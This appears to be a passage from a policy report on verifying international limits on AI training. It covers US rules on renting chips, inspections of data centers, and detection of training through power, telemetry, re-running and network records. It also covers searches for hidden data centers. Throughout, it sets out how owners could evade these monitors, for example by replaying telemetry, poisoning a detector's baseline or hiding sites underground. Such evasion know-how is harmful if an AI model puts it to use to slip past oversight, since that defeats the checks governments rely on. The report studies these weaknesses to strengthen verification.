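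BIS's reading of its older rule narrows this gap a little. BIS claims that exporters already need a license if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, however small the data center is. A Chinese customer that split its work to avoid the license requirement would therefore have to use no more than half of each data center's computing power. A more thorough remedy would have every provider report large rentals to one office, which could add them up by customer and by owner. The office would need to cover many countries, because a customer can rent in several at once.

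Some governments may refuse to take part. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work would move to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopted the same rules. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could work on a country that wants more American chips or depends on exports to the United States. They give BIS little leverage over China's own cloud companies, which it already restricts.

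Even where governments cooperate, few people are available to check on the operators. BIS had eight export-control officers working abroad in 2025, only one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress pays for it. According to an indictment, one officer who visited a warehouse in December 2025 saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled off real ones. A provider that lies about its customers can be just as hard to catch, because counting the chips correctly doesn't show who is using them.

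The rule also does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips installed there are not exports, so a Chinese company could in principle rent them without triggering section 744.24. Before the rule, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese companies toward American ones. Their interest in American facilities since November suggests he was right.

### Does BIS have the authority?

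Lawyers disagree about whether BIS may regulate chip rentals. Its power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. A customer who rents a chip receives none of these, as BIS itself used to advise. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud services. The law firm WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new law, and doubts whether current law supports every part of the rule.

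BIS argues that it is still regulating chips. It describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls," because exporters already need a license to send advanced chips to Chinese companies. Under the rule, a data center that starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose carries out a "transfer (in-country)," which the law covers. Tan thinks BIS could always have attached conditions about remote access to its export licenses. On that view, the rule is easiest to defend for new chips, because buyers accept the conditions with the sale, and harder to defend for chips that operators bought years ago, when BIS's published advice allowed renting them out.

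BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, because the phrase "for an entity" always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company or used mainly by one. It urges violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals "contestable." If a court rejected them, BIS could still apply the new limit to future sales. But announcing retroactive violations may make companies less willing to cooperate with the next rule, and checks by cloud providers depend heavily on that cooperation.

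BIS will have to enforce the rule, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the wording of the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the dispute by defining remote access as a kind of export. It would cover both American and foreign data centers and allow civil and criminal penalties. The House passed one version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised bill, which did not become law either. Even the revised bill would not create a slowdown, because it concerns access by foreign adversaries. Congress would have to pass a different law to limit American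 companies that rent American chips at home.

### Privacy, cost and foreign objections

Customers trust cloud providers with trade secrets and personal data, and may not want them to act as inspectors. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking, how they would protect what they learned, and whether the government would gain access to private information. Heim and colleagues reply that the duties would apply only to the few customers running workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and that providers would mostly use data they already collect for billing. That is a good answer for checks on identity and chip-hours, but a weaker one for rules that depend on the purpose of the work, like the recommender exemption, because a provider may need to look inside the customer's software to apply them.

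Foreign customers also have reason to suspect that the US government would use the records for spying. Tan lists intelligence gathering as one argument for leaving cloud access open, since US law lets agencies collect information about foreigners from American providers. A treaty would need to limit who may see the records and how they may use them. Otherwise Chinese companies would avoid American providers even for work the treaty allowed.

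Providers bear most of the cost of the checks. Tan warns that foreign data centers may buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, which would put them outside American rules. The risk is small for now because China has few AI chips to spare for export, but it could grow if Huawei increases production. Cutting off rentals also gives Chinese developers a reason to stop depending on Nvidia. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, a limit on Nvidia rentals would matter less to Chinese developers.

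Host countries would lose revenue, and Washington would set rules for data centers on their soil. China's commerce ministry called the November rule an abuse of export controls, and China could retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need for magnets. Tan also argued before the rule that Washington would lose its leverage once it cut off cloud access. Part of that leverage remains, because BIS can still grant or refuse licenses case by case.

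## Can inspectors tell what a declared data center is doing?

Cloud providers can check their customers, but nobody independent checks a company that trains models on its own chips. Most of the draft treaties would send inspectors to declared data centers to fill that gap. The inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips are present, that none of them run forbidden training, and that nobody has tampered with the chips or the monitoring equipment. They could count chips today, but finding out what the chips are computing is much harder if the owner wants to hide it.

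*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to evade all six.

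The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many accomplices a cheater has and how well they keep the secret. Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until there is much more research. Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips for months. Reaching the lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes about 370 H100s for ninety days, which is harder to detect.

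### Inspectors and cameras

Resident inspectors would check the racks against the chip registry. Cameras at the doors and loading docks would record equipment arriving or leaving, and seals would show whether anyone had opened a server. None of this needs new technology, which is why Barnett and colleagues gave data center inspections their highest readiness grade.

A rack looks the same on camera whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors need evidence about the computation itself to tell which it is doing.

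### Re-running a sample of the work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed checking declared training by repeating parts of it. The owner would keep a transcript of each run, with the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. At random moments, firmware would also compute a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short code that would change if the weights changed even slightly.

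Inspectors would later read the hashes from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. To test a transcript, the inspectors would load the weights saved at the start of a training segment, repeat the training steps on the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the weights saved at the end. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a false transcript that led to the same weights, but he leaves proving this as an open problem.

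Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would choose segments at random. Suppose 1 percent of a data center's work is undeclared and the owner has covered it with false records. Each random segment has a 99 percent chance of missing it, so after n segments:

chance of a catch = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Segments re-run | Chance of a catch if 1% is undeclared | Chance of a catch if 0.1% is undeclared |
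|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 460 | 99% | 37% |
| 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

These chances don't depend on the size of the data center, so checking a large site takes proportionally less work. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 percent is 1,000 chips, which could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, nearly three times the lowest ceiling. To enforce that ceiling, inspectors would have to detect as few as 370 chips, which could just reach it in the same period. They would need to check about 810 segments for a 95 percent chance of detecting that many.

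The calculation works only if the inspectors draw their segments from a complete record of what the chips did. If the owner writes the list, the owner can leave out the forbidden run, and inspectors will never find it by re-running the other work. Shavit's snapshots are meant to provide the complete record. Today's chips don't take them, and Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections. He relies on inspectors to notice the damage.

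Snapshots would make the number of inspectors manageable. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which is more computing power than exists now. To have a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require roughly ten times as many.

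Re-running also has technical problems. The same training run can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors must allow some difference, and an owner could exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. The company Amodo Design is developing a re-running method that would let auditors confirm that a data center is running an approved model. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes the method but gives no test results.

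### Evidence from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second on nine types of chip and used the data to build a program that recognizes AI training. The program was right 98.2 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a kind it had not seen before.

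A cloud provider could use this method on its customers, who control only their own software. But the owner of the chips controls the whole machine and could replay old readings from permitted work during a forbidden run. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold for an owner's chips only if the hardware prevents such replays.

Lucid Computing, a company of about 50 people, is developing software that runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The software would check whether a chip is running a particular model or being used for training, and report only yes or no. Free Times gives no test results for the software. The approach depends on the chip's security, and a government might not trust chips designed by a rival's companies. Baker and colleagues add that owners might have to replace older,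 insecure chips.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, proves, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a given reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, anyone could check a proof in about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). But producing a proof took 72 to 94 times as much computing as ordinary processing. At 72 times, a company that increased its computing by 1 percent could prove only one request in 7,200.

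FlashProve also worked with a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which companies don't usually use to run models. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version's top choice at every word. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). They could account for declared inference, but a proof that a chip produced one reply does not rule out training at other times.

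### Evidence from the network

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data center. It would sit on every external cable and compute hashes of the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the owner stored the data. The inspectors would then pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility for re-running. Inspectors would catch an owner who had altered the data because the hashes would no longer match.

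The device would also rewrite unused parts of each message and even out the timing, because an owner could hide information in either. Passive optical splitters would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner could confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

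This device would make it difficult to get a secretly trained model out of the building by cable, but it would not prevent the training. Since a frontier model fits on a portable drive, guards would also have to search people and equipment leaving the site. Taps on the cables between chips would capture evidence of the training, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

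### Evidence from power

During AI training, a data center's chips calculate together and then exchange results, and the site's power draw falls during each exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. The method would need only two readings a second from a meter at the data center's power supply.

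In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day if inspectors treated every five-minute reading separately. Of eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid training from up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but with a full day of readings inspectors could still detect at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data center, and a real site might have other equipment with a similar rhythm.

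Measurements closer to the chip are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 at Amodo and made five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. The most useful clue was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

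They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The program caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time when it had not seen the disguise before. The fourth mixed occasional updates to adapters into long stretches of inference, and the program caught it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

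A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a new kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a detector that uses recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different. On an H200 at Amodo, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and the test model was tiny.

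The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. An owner who secretly runs training during the recording can make the detector treat that training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely, and there was no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors could make the recording on their own chips, but the patterns might not carry over to the owner's chips.

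Power is a poor guide to how much computing a site has done, because the energy used per operation varies with the format of the numbers and the speed of the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that in the worst case, power readings from Nvidia A100s could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 percent of peak capacity over ninety days would be about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's training compute.

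### When running a model is part of training it

All of these detectors rely on the difference between training and inference, and reinforcement learning makes that difference less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then makes more attempts.

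In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are inference, and the developer can run them on separate chips, even in another building. Only the adjustment involves the weight updates that power sensors detect well. A detector could therefore correctly report that most of a site's chips are running inference while all of them are contributing to a training run. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains a complete weight update. The training that he and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, which adjusts a model on existing data, so their results don't show how the detectors would handle reinforcement learning.

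A compute ceiling has the same problem. Suppose 80 percent of a training run's computing goes into making attempts and 20 percent into adjusting the weights. If a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP counts only the adjustments, the developer can use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute that could settle how to count the attempts.

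Inspectors could instead trace the training data. A training transcript includes the attempts the model learned from, so a rule could require the owner to show where those attempts came from and to count the computing that produced them. Network records would help because replies to customers leave the site, while attempts used for training go into storage and are read back. But a developer could save ordinary customer conversations and train on them months later. The rule would have to specify whether the computing that produced those conversations counts, and counting all of it would put a popular chatbot over the ceiling.

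### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by restricting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips working on one training run have to share weight updates, and each update is roughly as large as the model. Sending an update for a one-terabyte model over a link of one gigabit per second would take more than two hours, while an ordinary training run exchanges updates about once a second. The same link could carry more than 600,000 tokens of chatbot replies per second, even at 200 bytes per token, so customers would hardly notice the restriction.

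A limit on link speed between small groups of chips would still have to allow fast links within each group, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Shavit suggested this kind of limit for chips exempt from monitoring, such as those for education and small research projects, but left open how inspectors would later verify past connections between the chips. Resident inspectors and cameras could watch the cabling. The limit would do little to stop developers from generating reinforcement learning attempts across many groups, since the attempts are mostly text and easy to send over a slow link. It would also be less effective if developers learned to train with less communication.

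### How ready the methods are

| Method | Best published result | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Not a matter for laboratory tests | Can't show what chips compute | Usable now |
| Re-running declared work | None reported for Amodo's method | Incomplete records; faked code or data | In development |
| The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy; 43–87% on the hardest disguises | Owner can falsify readings | Tested; needs tamper-proof hardware |
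| Trusted software on the chip | None reported for Lucid Computing's | Flaws or hidden access in the chip | In development |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Proof checked in 17 seconds | 72 to 94 times the computing cost | Research prototype |
| Recording network traffic | None | Models carried out by hand | Design only |
| Current probe on each chip | At least 99.9% of hidden-training windows | Training during the first recording | Tested on one H200 |
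| Power meter for a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised runs | Extreme variation between training steps | Simulated only |
| Limits on links | None | Training with less communication | Proposed |

The published tests cover separate parts of the problem, and none shows a full system working at a data center whose owner is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for experts to try to break the methods. A pilot at a willing company would help measure costs and false alarms, but testing whether the methods withstand a government's attempts to cheat would require a hostile test team.

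### Secrecy, cost and the owner's cooperation

The evidence that would best prove compliance includes the weights, data and training methods that AI companies most want to protect. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish tests from earthquakes when seismographs couldn't, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI verification faces the same trade-off, because each additional assurance can expose valuable information.

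Sensors carry some of this risk too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. They also found that sampling 256 times more slowly barely affected their detector, so a treaty could limit inspectors to slow probes. For re-running declared work, Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can guard, where the computers would report whether the results matched without showing the work to anyone. The two governments would first have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

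If each of 460 segments were an hour's work for 1,000 chips, re-running them would take about 0.2 percent of the computing that a 100,000-chip site does in ninety days. Storing the data for later checks and guarding the buildings could cost more than the re-running. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules as a whole would raise chip prices by a few percent, but gives no calculation.

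Every method here depends on the owner letting inspectors in, attaching their equipment and keeping the required records. A treaty could let inspectors treat refusal as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, so that owners gain nothing by obstructing them. It would also need to set a deadline for explaining a broken sensor or a missing file, because equipment can fail for innocent reasons.

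### Turning the chips off

If inspectors can't verify what a data center is computing, they can require it to shut down. At a site with 20,000 H100s, inspectors could disconnect the main power cables, seal the switches and check that the meter shows almost no power use. If they left 1 percent of the supply connected for lighting and security, the owner could use it to run about 200 chips, which would perform roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP in ninety days, half the lowest ceiling. The owner could also bring in generators, but resident inspectors would probably notice.

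David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, thinks in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on, making a treaty cheaper and so more likely. Shutting everything down would also stop inference, cutting off customers who had nothing to do with training. Governments could limit the damage by first shutting down sites that mostly do training, or by letting a site run only as many racks as inspectors could check.

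## Can a secret data center be found?

Inspections of declared data centers don't cover chips that an owner left off the declaration, so somebody also has to search for undeclared sites. Whether a search finds a site depends on how big it is and how hard its owner tries to hide it. Satellites can probably find an undisguised data center with 10,000 H100s, but a developer could exceed the lowest proposed ceilings with far fewer chips.

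### What gives a hidden site away

A data center needs a large power supply, and because almost all of that electricity turns into heat, it also needs cooling equipment outdoors. Building one takes months of visible work. Sales of chips, transformers and chillers leave records, and the people who install and run the equipment know where it is.

Satellites can search a whole country without its permission. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could use them within a year to look for new data centers, chip factories and power plants. But analysts are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centers from other data centers in satellite pictures, and may be able to tell data centers from other industrial buildings only by their cooling. Infrared images could help, because chips that run day and night keep a building at a nearly constant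 temperature.

Heat is easier to interpret from close up. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the construction-monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight with a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt data center building that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units were on the roof but cold, so the building wasn't running yet. But the drone crew already knew where the building was and could get there. Aircraft and drones show details a few centimeters across and can look at a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them.

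Utility records can reveal a load that barely changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer, but the bill wouldn't show what the customer was computing.

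Intercepting communications helps little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even underground ones, but only near the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching.

### The size at which a site stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a site would look like from outside at three sizes.

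A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, about the size of a supermarket. It would need tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so towers beside such a small building would be unusual. But the country has millions of smaller buildings, so analysts would also have to consider the size of the towers. Most small buildings that have them use compact rooftop units.

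A data center with 1,000 H100s needs about 1 megawatt of power. Manufacturers' standard designs at this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use them too. A data center with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

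The table adds the time each site would need to reach the proposed ceilings, using the same 35 percent utilization as before.

| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 1 month | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital | 1 month | 11 months | 90 years |
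| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 11 months | 9 years | 900 years |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP can work even if some sites are too small for satellites to find, because no site that small could finish such a run in a useful time by itself. Whether several could do it together depends on how well developers can train across many sites. Satellites alone can't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site that looks like a small hospital could exceed it in a month. The Compute Pause Button uses 10²⁵ FLOP as an example, which is also too low for satellites alone to enforce.

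### How good is the evidence for 10 megawatts?

The main test comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer, who published a program in 2025 that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

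Four sites are a small sample, and a program that finds half of all small data centers would miss all four one time in sixteen. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or lower for an intelligence agency with better images than the public can get. The test could include only sites that somebody already knew about, so the results show little about sites whose owners are hiding them.

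A search also needs few false alarms. If a program scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 harmless buildings to rule out. They could check the list against utilities' electricity records, because a building that looks ordinary but uses far too much power would deserve a visit. However, a government hiding its own site would not share those records.

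### What public sources have found

Epoch AI has the best-known public catalog of AI data centers. It counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator, run hardware specialized for AI, and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers. Its researchers start from news reports and existing databases, then check sites against satellite images, permits and company documents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had computing power equal to 199,000 H100s in September 2026 and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate relies partly on the cooling equipment visible from above.

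Koopmanschap and Barten found that the sites Epoch AI had cataloged held about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. The other 85 percent were not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It expects to miss some obscure ones, and it told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. The 15 percent is better read as a minimum for what a public search can find. Epoch AI can name the owners of a far larger share of the chips.

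Public searches also depend on builders not trying very hard to hide. American developers often use holding companies to keep projects quiet for commercial reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta's Wildcat LLC. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, still found more than 500 planned sites, so a holding company alone does little to hide a project. A government building in secret, however, could skip the public permits.

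The same problem affects attempts to identify AI sites automatically. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a program to pick out AI data centers by features such as how much power each rack uses and whether liquid cools the chips. The data came from public disclosures, which a secret site wouldn't make. Satellite images don't depend on disclosure, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check where permits and company announcements fall short. But *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that construction is so fast that some sites may not yet appear in the available images or maps.

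### When the owner is trying to hide

Concealment weakens all of these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger one difficult to hide. Electricity generated on site doesn't appear in utility records, and more companies may soon generate their own for lawful reasons. An underground site has no recognizable building for satellites to photograph, but it must still release its heat.

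*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that combining imperfect methods can cover the gaps in each. If three methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would find it would be seven in eight. The combined chance would be lower if concealment made the methods fail together, as it can when a site is put underground, which hampers both satellites and aircraft.

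*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the unusual case of a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would need 150 to 200 megawatts and about 75 to 100 sealed pods. Once it was running, the methods that work on land would be little use. Satellites can't see a pod 35 meters down, and in most coastal waters currents would spread the heat until it was lost in the natural variation of sea surface temperature. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but only from about 5 to 20 kilometers away. They would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, where ships, pumps and wind farms make similar sounds.

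Building the cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster this size would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can often spot one that has turned its transmitter off. Few shipyards can make the pods. Repairs would give observers more chances to find the cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing even a loose connection on the seabed would mean raising the pod, unless the owner had installed a lot of spare equipment.

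Teague and colleagues expect a cheater to prefer an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, to a seabed cluster. The first two are easier to maintain, and trucks and workers arriving at a factory attract little attention. They may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction is easier to hide. Officials would have the best chance of finding any of these sites if they were already watching when construction began. If a site was finished before a treaty took effect, officials would have only old images and records to search.

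### How many people would know

Whistleblowers and informants can reveal sites that satellites can't detect. Scher and colleagues propose combining these sources with police work, mandatory reporting, supply chain records and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected undeclared site. They also propose that intelligence agencies start looking for sites before the treaty takes effect, so that each side can compare the other's declaration with what it already knows.

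A whistleblower is more likely to expose a secret data center when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1 in 200 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63 percent a year, but with 20 it is only 10 percent. The 1 in 200 is invented for illustration, and the chance would be lower where whistleblowers could go to prison, but whatever the figure, a report is less likely when fewer people know. Smaller sites need fewer staff, so they are harder to find through whistleblowers, just as they are harder to find by their cooling equipment.

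A secret frontier project would also need researchers. Barnett points out that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if the best of them suddenly took unexplained jobs. Watching for this would help less against a project that only repeated published methods.

### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Counting chips limits how large a hidden cluster could be, even if nobody finds the building, because the cluster can't contain more chips than are missing from the count. Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

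A million H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days, nearly three times the highest proposed ceiling, so the limit alone provides little assurance. But one owner is unlikely to have all the missing chips, and a single site holding them would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The limit becomes more useful as registration improves. If only 20,000 chips were missing, as supporters of a hardwired pause hope, the largest possible hidden cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, enough to break a ban at 10²⁵ but far too little to break one at 10²⁷.

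The limit assumes that a chip with a known owner isn't in a secret site, which may be wrong. Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 missing chips had a known buyer. A government could also move chips that its own companies bought legally and tell the companies to report them as scrapped or in storage. Inspectors would have to see the chips or their remains before ruling out that they are in a secret site.

### Military sites

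Military sites are harder to check because a government can have legitimate reasons to keep inspectors out. Barnett expects that some governments will have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may refuse to let anyone track them. A government with no secret training project would then struggle to prove that it had none. Military and civilian AI also overlap. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on Chinese organizations, identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers and found documented military or defense-industry ties for 88 of them.

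A site can raise suspicion without any evidence of computing. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a speculative article by Joe Webster, discusses a closed complex of about 1,500 acres in southwest Beijing that shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that the complex's official purpose would explain the guards and the construction, but he acknowledges that there is no public evidence of AI computing there. Under a treaty, other governments would want to know whether the complex held AI chips, and Beijing would have good reasons to refuse an inspection either way.

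A dispute over access to a suspected site can last for years, as one did at Iran's Parchin military complex. In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to visit a building there where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. It did not get in until 2015, and in the meantime satellite images showed Iran demolishing structures and moving earth around the building. Three years would be more than enough to finish a training run and remove the chips.

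Measuring the electricity entering a military base might settle some cases without an inspection inside. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can't run on a base that draws only 2 megawatts and has no generators of its own. A base with a shipyard or a large radar station uses much more electricity, so the measurement would rule out less there. In other cases, governments would depend on spying. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's consent.

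### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two enrichment plants, which concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need, are the best-known examples of hidden facilities that were found. Iran had been building the first, at Natanz, for roughly two years when an exiled opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Commercial satellite images confirmed the construction that year, and the IAEA visited in February 2003. The second, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The United States, Britain and France publicly exposed it in September 2009, after their intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time. Older satellite images showed that construction had been under way since at least 2006.

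In both cases satellite images were most useful once somebody knew where to look, which supports spending on informants as well as satellites. Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it was exposed, so governments still had time to respond. A secret data center would leave them much less time, because its owner could start training as soon as the chips were installed. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If it stayed hidden for two years after opening, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

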